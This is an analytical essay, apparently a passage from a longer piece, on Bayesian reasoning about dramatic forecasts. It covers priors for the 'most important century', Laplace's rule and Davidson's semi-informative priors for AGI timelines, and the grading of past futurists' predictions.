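The philosopher Toby Ord thinks it is a mistake to give every century an equal chance of being the decisive one, because some decisive events can happen only once. If humanity dies out in one century, it can't die out in a later one, so later centuries have a smaller chance of being decisive. Ord assumes a constant but unknown chance of a decisive event in any century, provided that none has happened before, and revises his estimate of it to account for the centuries that have passed without one. After about 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens*, the estimate for the next century is about 1 in 2,000. He prefers to count lives instead of years. About one in 20 of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so by that count the chance is about 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 on the version of the calculation he favours.

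| Starting point | Starting probability | Ratio needed for 15% | Ratio needed for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for each of 10 million centuries | 1 in 10 million | 1.8 million | 4.3 million |
| Equal chance for each of 100,000 centuries | 1 in 100,000 | 17,600 | 42,900 |
| Ord's prior, counting centuries | 1 in 2,000 | 353 | 857 |
| Karnofsky's allowance for our early position | 1 in 1,000 | 176 | 428 |
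| Ord's prior, counting lives | 1 in 20 | 3.4 | 8.1 |

With the last of these priors, a forecaster could reach 15% on evidence about as strong as one barely significant trial.

MacAskill rejects Ord's prior in a footnote, objecting that it treats "most influential" differently from other superlatives, such as "funniest" and "most beautiful". This seems unfair, because extinction prevents later events, while a beautiful person doesn't prevent a more beautiful one from being born later. MacAskill's stronger objection is that Ord's prior would have led people to expect the decisive event long ago. If the chance per century is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of getting through 2,000 centuries without an event is 1 in 2,001.

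A listener who can't choose between the two kinds of prior might mix them, giving 90% weight to the one that assigns an equal chance to each of 10 million centuries and 10% to Ord's prior, counting lives. If history so far has contained no decisive event, that is evidence against Ord's prior. If the past is divided into 20 stretches with equal numbers of lives, Ord's prior gave a chance of only 1 in 21 that none of them would contain a decisive event, while the other prior made this nearly certain. Her weight on Ord's prior therefore falls from 10% to about 0.5%. Multiplying that by 1 in 20 gives about 1 in 4,000, rather than the 1 in 200 she would get without the update. She would need a likelihood ratio of around 700 to reach 15%.

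In *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, Buck Shlegeris agrees that our position is surprising, but he thinks the surprise is in how early we live. Suppose again that a trillion trillion people will live. The chance that a randomly chosen person is among the first 100 billion is one in ten trillion. Shlegeris estimates that roughly a tenth of those 100 billion are alive today, so being in the most influential generation is only ten times as surprising as being that early. Anyone who believes we are that early has already accepted nearly all of the improbability. Shlegeris sees nothing odd in early generations having unusual influence, since they are few, they live close together, and they may invent dangerous technologies before they invent protections.

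But we don't know that we are early, because we know roughly how many people came before us but not how many will follow. Shlegeris accepts this and concludes that anyone who finds it too improbable to be so early should doubt that the future will be so large, or suspect that they live in a simulation. If he is right, the tiny prior is mainly a problem for people who predict an enormous future, and a forecaster who expects great changes by 2100 but makes no claim about the galaxy doesn't have to overcome it.

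### A transformative century may not be the most important one

Some readers of Karnofsky's essay complained that it was easy to confuse the claim that transformative AI will arrive this century with the claim that this is the most important century. Karnofsky does distinguish them, giving the first a probability of two-thirds, at least twice what he gives the second.

The chance that transformative AI arrives this century can be much higher than the chance that this century is the most important, depending on how many comparable changes come later. Suppose AI changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and three more changes of that size follow in later centuries. If each of the four is equally likely to matter most, this century has a 25% chance of being the most important, provided transformative AI arrives. Multiplying by the two-thirds chance that it arrives this century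 gives about 17%. With 39 later changes instead of three, the result is under 2%, although people alive today would have just as much to prepare for. But AI might speed up research so much that several of the later changes also happen this century, which would raise the figure again.

Someone who puts the probability that this is the most important century at 1 in 1,000, and accepts a 25% chance that transformative AI would make it so, can't consistently give transformative AI more than a 1 in 250 chance of arriving this century. MacAskill argues this way against a theory he associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the first AI far more intelligent than people determines the whole future. He argues that if we can't believe we live at the hinge of history, we have to reject that theory. But someone can reject the 25% figure instead and still give transformative AI a two-thirds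 chance of arriving by 2100, as long as they give it only a 0.15% chance of making this century the most important. They then need a reason for being so sure that something bigger will come later.

### "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence"

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized this maxim in *Broca's Brain* (1979) while discussing levitation, visits by alien spacecraft and the belief that razor blades stay sharp inside pyramids. David Deming complains in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (2016) that Sagan never defined "extraordinary". Marcello Truzzi, who had used a similar phrase, defined it as "unexpected", but what people expect depends on their experience. Someone who had always lived in the tropics might find it extraordinary that water can freeze.

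Deming thinks that people misuse the maxim that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence to dismiss new ideas. In 2007, for example, a group of geologists proposed that a comet or asteroid had struck North America about 12,900 years ago and caused a period of cooling. They cited layers of sediment from that time that contained glass and carbon spherules, extra iridium and signs of widespread fire, but critics still invoked the maxim. Based on his reading of the philosopher David Hume, Deming would call a claim extraordinary only if a massive amount of evidence directly contradicts it, not merely because it is new or most people reject it. He also holds that extraordinary evidence is just a very large number of ordinary observations.

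This definition is too lenient. It would exempt most dramatic forecasts from the maxim, since many of them are new but few contradict a mass of observations. A claim can be very improbable without contradicting any observation, such as the claim that ticket 417,203 will win next week's lottery when a million tickets are on sale. It works better to define an extraordinary claim by its low starting probability and extraordinary evidence by its high likelihood ratio. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013), a paper on standards of proof in particle physics, gives an example. Physicists would need extremely strong data before they announced that proton collisions fail to conserve energy, even if the data they already had fitted that idea better than conservation of energy.

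*Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) cautions that arguing for a higher starting probability is different from claiming that something is almost certainly true. Its author once gave a very small probability to another technological species having lived on Earth before us, assuming it would have left obvious traces, but later raised that probability while still thinking the idea unlikely. Karnofsky likewise argues for 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10 million, and he doesn't need extraordinary evidence to do so.

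### Why people can believe a lottery report

Hume argued in "Of Miracles" (1748) that testimony carries less weight the more unusual the reported event is. Richard Price, who prepared Bayes's work for publication after Bayes died, answered that people believe a lottery result they read in a newspaper, even though any particular result is extremely improbable.

Readers are right to believe a newspaper's report of the winning lottery number, even though any particular number was very unlikely to win. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets, and a newspaper prints the correct winning number 99% of the time. When it makes a mistake, it is equally likely to print any of the other 999,999 numbers. Today it prints 417,203. If that ticket won, the chance of this report was 0.99. If another ticket won, the newspaper had to make a mistake (a chance of 0.01) and print this particular wrong number (1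 in 999,999), which together have a chance of about 1 in 100 million. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 99 million. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 999,999 by this ratio gives odds of 99 to 1, so the report is 99% likely to be correct.

So a line in a newspaper can be extraordinary evidence. MacAskill's comparison between informal arguments and a medical trial doesn't show much, because a barely significant trial is weak evidence by everyday standards.

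The newspaper's report is such strong evidence because its mistakes are spread over so many numbers. Deming describes an example from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in which an urn holds a million balls and only one is black. Suppose a witness sees one ball drawn and names its colour correctly 99% of the time. In a million such draws, the witness would see the black ball about once but would call about 10,000 white balls black. A report of "black" is therefore true only about one time in 10,000, even though the witness is as reliable as the newspaper. The likelihood ratio is only 99 because there are just two possible answers, so every mistake about a white ball produces a report of "black".

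Mistakes in lottery reports can also be concentrated on one ticket. If half of the newspaper's mistakes name the editor's ticket, a report that the editor has won has a likelihood ratio of 198, but only about one in 5,000 such reports is true.

MacAskill makes a similar point with a pack of cards. Any particular order of 52 cards has a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, but someone who deals out a jumbled pack has no reason to doubt what she sees. If the cards come out in perfect order, she should suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill calls a result like this "fishy", because another fairly plausible explanation would make it likely. He thinks the impression that we live at the hinge of history is fishy in the same way. People notice what is happening around them more than what happened long ago or might happen later, and people who want more done about the risk of extinction may be inclined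 to overestimate that risk.

A forecast is like the lottery report when its method could have produced many different answers and its errors would have been spread across them. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse over a certain town on a certain afternoon 50 years from now has picked one day out of thousands. People can believe her because a mistake in the calculation would probably have produced a different day.

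A forecast of enormous change within the forecaster's lifetime is usually more like the report of a black ball. The possible answers are roughly "soon", "later" and "never", and people can arrive at "soon" because they are hopeful, frightened or looking for investors. Naming an exact year doesn't help if the same method would have produced some year in the near future regardless of the truth. A listener needs to know how often the method predicts a great change when none follows. If it does so in 5% of those cases, and in 60% of the cases where a great change does follow, its prediction of change has a likelihood ratio of 12. The same test applies to forecasts of continuity, so someone who predicts "no change" every time provides no evidence, even if he is usually right.

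### Thorstad's use of the maxim

The philosopher David Thorstad has used Sagan's maxim against several dramatic forecasts. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he applies it to the claim that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they far surpass human intelligence. His blog post *Epistemics* (2023) extends the argument to beliefs common in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He considers three of them extraordinary: that humanity faces a very high risk of extinction or permanent collapse, that this risk may soon fall by many orders of magnitude, and that AI or the world economy may grow extremely fast. He argues that it isn't enough to show that such things are possible or to offer a few suggestive considerations.

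Thorstad illustrates the problem with two claims about other subjects. The economist Robin Hanson puts substantial weight on the idea that secret groups, on Earth or beyond it, are behind some of the thousand or so most dramatic UFO reports. Thorstad objects that Hanson dismisses ordinary error with hardly any argument. This is a strong objection, because the likelihood ratio depends on how many dramatic reports people would make if no such groups were involved. Yudkowsky claimed that the Bank of Japan's tight monetary policy had cost the country trillions of dollars, and cited the growth that followed a change of policy in 2013. Thorstad points to data that show no clear change in the growth trend at that date. If growth of about 2% was just as likely under the old policy, it has a likelihood ratio of 1.

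The maxim is harder to apply to forecasts of growth. In the post, Thorstad calls these forecasts extraordinary because most observers do, and he doesn't give a starting probability. Davidson gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing explosive growth this century. To reach 10% from a starting probability of 1 in 1,000, he needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 111, but if he starts from 1 in 50, a ratio of about 5 is enough. Defenders of such forecasts can reply that growth has sped up greatly before, so a starting probability as low as 1 in 1,000 is hard to justify. Deming would also object to Thorstad's reasoning, since he denies that going against majority opinion makes a claim extraordinary.

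Shlegeris argues that anyone who gives a fair chance to a very long future is already committed to the risk of extinction falling close to zero at some point, and doesn't need separate extraordinary evidence for it. If the risk stayed at 0.1% per century, humanity would have about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 centuries and almost no chance of lasting a million. But this argument doesn't show that the risk will fall soon, which is the claim Thorstad finds extraordinary.

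### Whether people in the most important century could know it

Karnofsky objects more generally to demands for overwhelming evidence. Presumably some people will live in the most important century, and he thinks we should be suspicious of any way of reasoning that would reliably lead them to conclude that they don't.

Taken literally, this would rule out some good reasoning. Before a lottery draw, each of a million ticket holders should believe that she will lose. One of them will be wrong, but she reasoned as well as the others did. She would be reasoning badly only if she still believed it after seeing her number in the newspaper. A fairer test of a standard is whether it would let people in the most important century change their minds if they had good evidence.

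We can try this out with MacAskill's figures. Suppose there are 10,000 centuries, and impressive signs appear in the most important one and in 1% of the others. About 101 centuries then show the signs, and people in each should give their own century about a 1% chance of being the most important. People in the most important century would still think it unlikely that they lived there, but only because their evidence couldn't distinguish their century from 100 false alarms. If the signs appeared in just 1 in 10,000 of the other centuries, the same standard would raise their estimate to about 50%.

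Karnofsky adds in a footnote that overwhelming evidence may not be available when people need it. He is right, so people in the most important century might never have good grounds for believing they live in it. His complaint does succeed against anyone who dismisses every wild-sounding claim, because no evidence could change that person's mind.

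## Counting years of effort without success

Someone open to evidence for a dramatic forecast may still object that people have been trying to bring the change about for decades without success. That is evidence against the forecast, and we can calculate how strong it is. Failed attempts are different from failed predictions, since people can work on something for decades without anyone predicting when they will finish.

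The calculation starts from a problem Laplace posed. If all you know about the universe is that the sun has risen on each of the N days so far, how likely is it to rise tomorrow? Dividing the number of sunrises by the number of days gives 100% even after only three days, which is far too confident.

Laplace assumed that the sun has the same chance, p, of rising each day, and that before the first day p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A game with random numbers gives his answer without any calculus. Draw a number between 0 and 1 and call it p. Each day, draw another number, and let the sun rise if it is lower than p. The sun rises on all N days only if p is the highest of the N + 1 numbers drawn so far. Each number is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance is 1/(N + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of N + 1 sunrises in a row is 1/(N + 2). Dividing this by 1/(N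 + 1) gives the chance that the sun rises tomorrow if it has risen every day so far:

(N + 1)/(N + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. After three sunrises, it gives a probability of 4/5 that the sun will rise the next day. That is the fraction of days with a sunrise if you add two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

For a project that has failed N times, the rule gives a chance of 1/(N + 2) that the next attempt will succeed. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He dated the effort to build it from the 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College that founded the field of AI, so it had failed for 64 years by the end of 2020. The chance of failing in all of the next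 16 years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or 80%. The rule therefore gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

Davidson thought this was much too high, because the same rule implies that in 1956 the researchers had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The rule's answer also depends on how you divide up the time. If each attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the ten-year chance rises to 99%.

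### A lower chance for the first attempt

Davidson kept Laplace's method but replaced the 50% with a more sensible number. In his model, effort comes in "trials", which are calendar years in the simplest version. Each trial has the same unknown chance of success. The first-trial probability, f, is the chance of success you would have assigned to the first trial before anyone had tried.

If f is 1/300, you can imagine a record of 300 earlier trials with one success. After n real failures the record has one success in 300 + n trials, so the chance that the next trial succeeds is

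1/(1/f + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where f is 1/2. To find the chance of no success in the next k trials, multiply the chances of failure as before. They cancel in the same way and leave

(1/f + n − 1)/(1/f + n + k − 1)

With f = 1/300, 64 failures and 16 years to go, the chance of no AGI by 2036 is 363/379, or 95.8%, so the chance of AGI by then is about 4%. Other values of f give very different answers.

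| First-trial probability | Even chance of success within | Yearly chance after 64 failures | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 49 years | 1/114 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 1/164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 1/364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 years | 1/1,064 | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 2,999 years | 1/3,064 | 0.5% |

The 64 years of failure matter a great deal to someone who thought AGI would be easy but very little to someone who thought it would be hard. They cut an initial estimate of 1/2 per year to 1/66, but they cut 1/1,000 only to 1/1,064. Likelihood ratios follow the same pattern. If the true chance is 1 in 20 each year, the probability of 64 failures in a row is about 4%. If it is 1 in 300, the probability is about 81%, so the failures favour 1 in 300 over 1 in 20 by a factor of about 21. They favour 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 300 by a factor of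 only 1.2.

The objection that people have been trying for decades is therefore a good answer to anyone confident of success within a few years. It can't justify a 1% forecast for AGI by 2036, because someone who gives that figure must already have thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take many centuries. Davidson concludes that any forecast below about 5% depends mainly on what the forecaster believed before the effort began.

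Later failures make even less difference. If nobody builds AGI by the end of 2026, that adds six failures, and with f = 1/300 the yearly chance falls from 1/364 to 1/370. The chance of success by 2036 falls to 2.6%, almost entirely because 10 years are left instead of 16. The chance of success within the next 16 years stays at about 4.2%.

### Choosing the first-trial probability

The forecast depends so heavily on f that the objection to the forecast becomes an objection to the value Davidson chose for f. He chose it by comparing AGI with several reference classes.

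He thought the most relevant comparison was with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 scientific and technological successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out fields that failed, it makes success look too likely, so he assumed a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years, which gives f = 1/300. Mathematical conjectures provide better data but are less like AGI. The research group AI Impacts found that a notable unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year.

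Two other comparisons put upper limits on f. If only two inventions in history have changed work and society as much as AGI would, then f should be below about 1/130, after allowing for how much faster technology advances now. And if scientists are trying to build ten such technologies, a value of f much above 1/100 would imply that they will finish an implausible number of them in the next decade.

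Davidson settled on 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and says that a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. Some of his reviewers suggested comparing AGI with very old ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the moon. That class includes at least one success, but it would probably give a lower f.

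A reader who commented on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the model, went further, arguing that the method is useless because there is no clear-cut "first trial" and nobody can sensibly give it a probability. But a forecaster can instead state the chance she would have given to success in the first 100 years, and work backwards to f. If she then counts months instead of years, f becomes about 1/3,600, and the chance by 2036 is still 4.2%. She still has to defend the 25% for the first 100 years, though, and the 11 successes don't show how many comparable projects failed.

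She also has to decide how quickly to learn from failure. In Davidson's usual version she imagines one success in 300 trials, but she could instead imagine half a success in 150. Both give the same first-trial probability, but the second imaginary record is shorter, so real failures count for more. After 64 of them, the yearly chance is 1/428 instead of 1/364, and the chance by 2036 is 3.6%. Davidson finds both versions reasonable.

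### Measuring effort in research and computing

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, because far more people worked on AI in 2019 than in 1959. Davidson's second version of the model therefore defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. A field that grows at a steady percentage rate gets the same number of trials every year, and a field that grows faster gets more.

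He took 4.3% a year, the average growth of American research since 1930, as typical. AI research had been growing by about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers, so he counted each calendar year as about two and a half ordinary ones. The 64 years of failure then count as about 160, and the 16 years to come as about 40. With f still at 1/300 for an ordinary year, the chance of no success by 2036 is 459/499, so the chance of AGI by then is about 8%. The extra future attempts raise the estimate by more than the extra past failures lower it.

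Another version counts increases in the computing used to train the largest AI system. Davidson had to guess how increases in computing compare with increases in research. An OpenAI analysis found that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a given score on an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total research had roughly doubled over the same period, so he treated one doubling of research as equal to about five doublings of computing.

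The largest training run in 2020, for the language model GPT-3, cost about $4.6 million. Davidson assumed that the price of computing would fall 100-fold by 2036. His model gives a 7% chance of AGI by that date if the largest run then costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. He averaged these figures with higher ones based on the computing done by a human brain up to age 30, or by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, and arrived at 15%.

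To get a single estimate, he weighted each of the three ways of measuring effort at 30% and the possibility that AGI is impossible at 10%. The weighted average of 4%, 8%, 15% and zero is 8.1%. His full calculation also reduces the weight of any version that made success before 2020 likely, and gives 7.5%, which he rounds to 8%. For later dates, he assumed that growth in research and computing would slow after 2036. Karnofsky gives the figures for 2060.

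| AGI by the end of | Low estimate | Best guess | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| 2060 | 3% | 13% | 25% |
| 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The low estimates use f = 1/1,000, ignore computing, and give 20% weight to AGI being impossible. The high estimates use f = 1/100 and mostly start counting in 2000, so they include far fewer failures.

### What growth since 2021 implies

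In Davidson's model, the rapid growth in effort since he wrote his report doesn't necessarily make success more likely. It adds to the number of failed attempts, and to the number of future attempts only if it continues.

The version that counts research shows this. If the total research done to date kept growing by 11% a year, the six years to the end of 2026 are worth 15 ordinary years, and the next ten are worth 25. The chance of AGI by 2036, given none by 2026, is then 5%. Now suppose the number of researchers has grown by 21% a year since 2020, the rate at which attendance at the largest AI conferences grew between 2011 and 2018. The total grows more slowly than that at first because it includes all the earlier work, so the six years are worth only about 18 ordinary ones. If the number of researchers keeps growing at that rate, the next ten years are worth about 41, and the chance by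 2036 is 8%. If it stays level after 2026 instead, those ten years are worth about 22, and the chance is 4.4%, which is lower than if the total had grown by 11% a year throughout.

Growth in computing can be counted in the same way. On Davidson's conversion, each doubling of the largest training run counts as about 3.3 ordinary years, so a 1,000-fold increase adds about 33. If the largest run had grown that much since 2020 without producing AGI, the chance of success per ordinary year would have fallen only from about 1/493 to 1/526, so even a huge increase in computing without success is only mild evidence that AGI is out of reach.

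### Earlier start dates and unequal attempts

A sceptic could start counting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since civilisation began. With f = 1/300, this reduces the chance of AGI by 2036 to 0.2%, but it gives a Bronze Age year the same weight as a modern one. Davidson also tried weighting years by population, economic growth or technological progress. Depending on the measure, the period before 1956 then counts as 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance by 2036 is about 3%. Starting in 2000, when computers as powerful as the brain first became affordable by one estimate, raises the chance only to 4.8%.

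The model also assumes that every trial has the same chance of success, but nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because too many other things had to come first. Davidson tested this assumption by supposing instead that AGI requires several separate achievements. If the chance of finishing in the first 100 years stays at 25%, success becomes less likely in the early decades and more likely in the later ones. The chance of AGI by 2036 then rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with 100.

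This assumes that we don't know how many of the achievements are still missing. If we know that three are, and that people have been working on each since 1956, the result is very different. Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance by 2036. If they are independent, the chance of achieving all three by then is 0.8%. A sceptic who can name three such obstacles has a much better argument than one who only counts years. Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose that AGI required 1,000 achievements and researchers had already managed 997. The calculation would still give 0.8%, as if the 997 successes were no evidence about the last three.

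### The chance that the goal is unreachable

Alchemists tried for centuries to turn lead into gold, and no amount of extra effort would have made their methods work. In the model described so far, effort always succeeds eventually, so a forecaster should also assign some probability to the possibility that nobody can reach the goal.

Suppose she starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and uses f = 1/300 if it is possible. The 64 failures were certain if AGI is impossible, and had a probability of 299/363, or 82%, if it is possible. So her probability that AGI is impossible rises from 20% to 23%, and her chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 3.2%. With f = 1/10, 64 failures would have been very surprising if AGI is possible, and her probability that it is impossible would have risen from 20% to 67%. Davidson takes this as a reason to avoid such high values of f, because a few decades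 without success shouldn't make anyone two-thirds sure that a goal is impossible.

He gives AGI a fairly low chance of being impossible because most experts think it is feasible and the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist. Someone looking for the elixir of life has no such example, so she should start with a much higher chance that it is impossible. She should also count many more centuries of failure.

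### Gott's argument from elapsed time

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a simpler argument in *Nature* that uses only how long something has lasted so far. Suppose you come across something at a random moment in its lifetime. There is a 50% chance that you are in the middle half of that lifetime, which means its remaining life is between a third of its present age and three times its present age. Gott had seen the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. His argument implies a 50% chance that it would last between about three and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later. One correct prediction that had a 50% chance of being right is weak evidence for a method.

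More generally, Gott's formula gives something that has lasted n years an n/(n + k) chance of lasting at least k more. Laplace's rule gives (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), which is almost the same when n is large. After 64 years without AGI, Gott's formula also gives a 20% chance that the wait will end within 16 years.

Davidson objects to this kind of reasoning with the example of a building that has stood for a month. We shouldn't expect it to come down in about another month, because we know that most buildings last much longer. Gott's argument leaves out such knowledge, while Davidson's model includes it through f. After 64 years without AGI, Gott's formula gives a 50% chance of success in the next 64 years, while Davidson's model with f = 1/300 gives 15%. After 10,000 years of failure, Davidson's model would give a 49% chance for the next 10,000, because the failures would by then far outweigh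 the original guess. Gott's argument is therefore most useful for things that have already lasted much longer than we would have expected, or when we know nothing about how long such things usually last.

A comment on the online version of the *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines* applies similar reasoning to people instead of years. If the number of people interested in when AGI will arrive keeps doubling until it does, about half of all those people will live during the last doubling, so a randomly chosen one should expect AGI within about one more doubling. If interest grows by 11% a year, that is less than seven years. But with interest growing at the same rate, someone who followed this rule in 1970 or 1990 would also have expected AGI within seven years. The rule doesn't account for the doublings that have already passed without success. In Davidson's model, the first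 doubling of total research had only about a 6% chance of producing AGI.

### Evidence the method leaves out

Davidson asks what someone should believe if she went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort went into AI each year and whether anyone had built AGI. She doesn't know what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving or what researchers expect.

This makes sense only if that other evidence is hard to interpret. The model is unsuitable for predicting a product launch that the company has already announced, or the next step of a trend as steady as Moore's law. It also works badly for events with obvious early signs. We can rule out a large colony on Mars within the next few years because nobody has started building one, so the model would be more useful for predicting when construction will start.

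In 2021 Davidson thought his short-term estimates were too high because they left out evidence that AI systems were still far from AGI. A forecaster who agrees can count the next few years as failures in advance. When Davidson did this for the years up to 2025, his best guess for the chance of AGI by 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%. Other evidence suggested higher chances. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* compares Davidson's figures with a survey of AI researchers, which implied a chance of about 20% by 2036 and 50% by 2060. A separate estimate, based on the cost of training an AI model as large as a human brain, gave about 50% by 2055.

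Karnofsky needs much less evidence for his forecasts if he starts from Davidson's probabilities than if he starts from a count of centuries, which required likelihood ratios of 176 or more. Moving from Davidson's 13% to Karnofsky's 50% by 2060 takes a ratio of about 6.7. Moving from 20% to two-thirds by 2100 takes a ratio of 8, and moving from 8% to 10% by 2036 takes about 1.3. But Davidson's probabilities already include the growth of research and computing, so Karnofsky needs evidence of another kind, such as what the systems can do or how quickly they are improving.

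## Collecting and grading past predictions

People also doubt dramatic forecasts because so many earlier ones failed. Measuring how often such forecasts fail requires collecting old predictions and grading them. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future and warned against selecting only those famous for getting something big right.

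The grader has to choose whose predictions to collect, how to treat vague ones, and whether to count a prediction that comes true late as wrong. The grader must also decide how much credit a difficult prediction deserves and what to compare the final score with. These choices can greatly change the result. Different people have scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil's record anywhere from 3% to 94%.

### Choosing whose predictions to grade

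A fair sample of past predictions has to be chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out. The lists that are easiest to find are the least useful, because collections of famous blunders contain only failures and futurists advertising their own records mostly mention their successes.

In 2022 Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He found their names by searching for "Big Three", a phrase he vaguely remembered people using for some group of writers. Arb left out the fiction that had made them famous. It gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of their non-fiction, and used software and manual reading to find hundreds of predictions related to technology. Most had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same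 author's dated predictions. Karnofsky used only those that looked at least 30 years ahead.

One of Karnofsky's readers doubted that this sample was neutral, because writers whose imagined futures soon look ridiculous may never become classics. The reader gave C. S. Lewis's space trilogy as a possible example. Another reader pointed out that Asimov was hardly an amateur, since he wrote a huge amount of popular science and often discussed the future on television. Both objections are reasonable, but the selection for accuracy can't have been very strong, because Heinlein's books became classics despite his poor record of predictions.

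Choosing forecasters by a different rule can produce a much worse record. One grader started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and among those whose predictions were definite enough to score, the best was right 10% of the time. The grader was also stricter than Arb, so the choice of forecasters explains only part of the difference.

### What to do with vague predictions

Arb sorted the predictions into unambiguously right, unambiguously wrong, and "ambiguous or near miss". Karnofsky leaves out the third group when he calculates hit rates. The last two columns of the table show the hit rates if those predictions count as wrong, or as half right.

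| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate, third group left out | Third group wrong | Third group half right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 45% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 47% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 34% |

None of these treatments is quite right, because the third group mixes near misses with ambiguous predictions, which graders should treat separately. A near miss is a definite prediction that turned out to be narrowly wrong, so it belongs in the total. An ambiguous prediction may have no correct grade, so it makes sense to leave it out.

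Some of the predictions that Arb graded as right are also vague. One was that people "may well" use computers to the full to foster creativity, which no outcome could have refuted. Another was a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport too predictable. A third was that the consequences of pollution would become more apparent, which was already happening. A strict grader would remove the first two from the list and at least count the third as easy.

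Excluding predictions too strictly can also bias the sample. If a grader throws out every prediction that contains "may" or "perhaps", only the confident ones remain, so she can't use them to conclude that futurists are too confident. It would be better to record the hedged predictions separately and check whether they came true less often than the confident ones. If they did, the forecasters knew something about how uncertain they were.

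Vagueness can lower a forecaster's score as well as raise it. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil*, which reports one attempt to grade Ray Kurzweil's predictions, noted that a grader who misunderstands a prediction ends up grading a more or less random statement about the future, and most of those are false. A forecaster who grades his own vague predictions scores them too generously, because he can always remember meaning the version that came true.

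### Grading one prediction under several rules

In 1949 Heinlein wrote that we would have space travel "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb graded the prediction wrong. A reader objected in the comments on Karnofsky's essay that Heinlein wrote this eight years before Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and didn't say how many people would travel. The person who collected Arb's data replied that Heinlein meant mass travel. Shortly before that line, a husband tells his wife that when she is as old and frail as Aunt Jane, she will go to the Moon and like it. The reader found a copy of the text and agreed that the context suggested mass travel, although Heinlein could have claimed that the words covered any space travel.

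If the prediction is one of the 41 that Heinlein got wrong in the table above, other rules would change his record as follows.

| Rule | Grade | Heinlein's record | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read it in context, as ordinary people travelling in space by 1999 | Wrong | 19 of 60 | 31.7% |
| Leave it out, because careful readers disagree | None | 19 of 59 | 32.2% |
| Give it half credit | Half right | 19.5 of 60 | 32.5% |
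| Split it into "someone travels" and "ordinary people travel" | One right, one wrong | 20 of 61 | 32.8% |
| Read it literally, as anyone travelling in space by 1999 | Right | 20 of 60 | 33.3% |

The choice of grading rule hardly matters when it affects one prediction among 60, but it matters more in small samples. Only 17 of Heinlein's resolved predictions counted as difficult, and one of those was right, so regrading one more as right would double his hit rate on difficult predictions from 6% to 12%.

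A rule also has to apply to every prediction, and a literal reading doesn't always favour the forecaster. Heinlein predicted that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft through a continental radar network. Arb had graded this as right, apparently because of autopilots and a US Air Force command post. The reader took the prediction to mean that a central computer would fly the planes, which hasn't happened, and Arb agreed to change the grade to ambiguous. If the reader is right about both predictions, the two changes cancel out and Heinlein's hit rate stays the same.

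They also disagreed about a third prediction, that interplanetary travel was waiting at your front door, "C.O.D." (cash on delivery). Arb's collector thought this meant travel so cheap and normal that consumers would buy it. The reader thought it meant the technology would be ready as soon as someone was willing to pay. But he found that Heinlein wrote in 1965 that we were now paying for it. Nobody has yet travelled to another planet, which counts against the prediction even on the reader's interpretation.

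Splitting the space travel prediction seems best, because it records what Heinlein got right as well as what he got wrong. But splitting raises most people's scores. Suppose a prediction has three parts, each with an independent 70% chance of coming true. The whole prediction has a 34% chance of being right, but a grader who scores the parts separately should expect 70% of them to be right. Graders therefore need to split everyone's predictions in the same way before comparing them.

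### From 94% to 3% for the same forecaster

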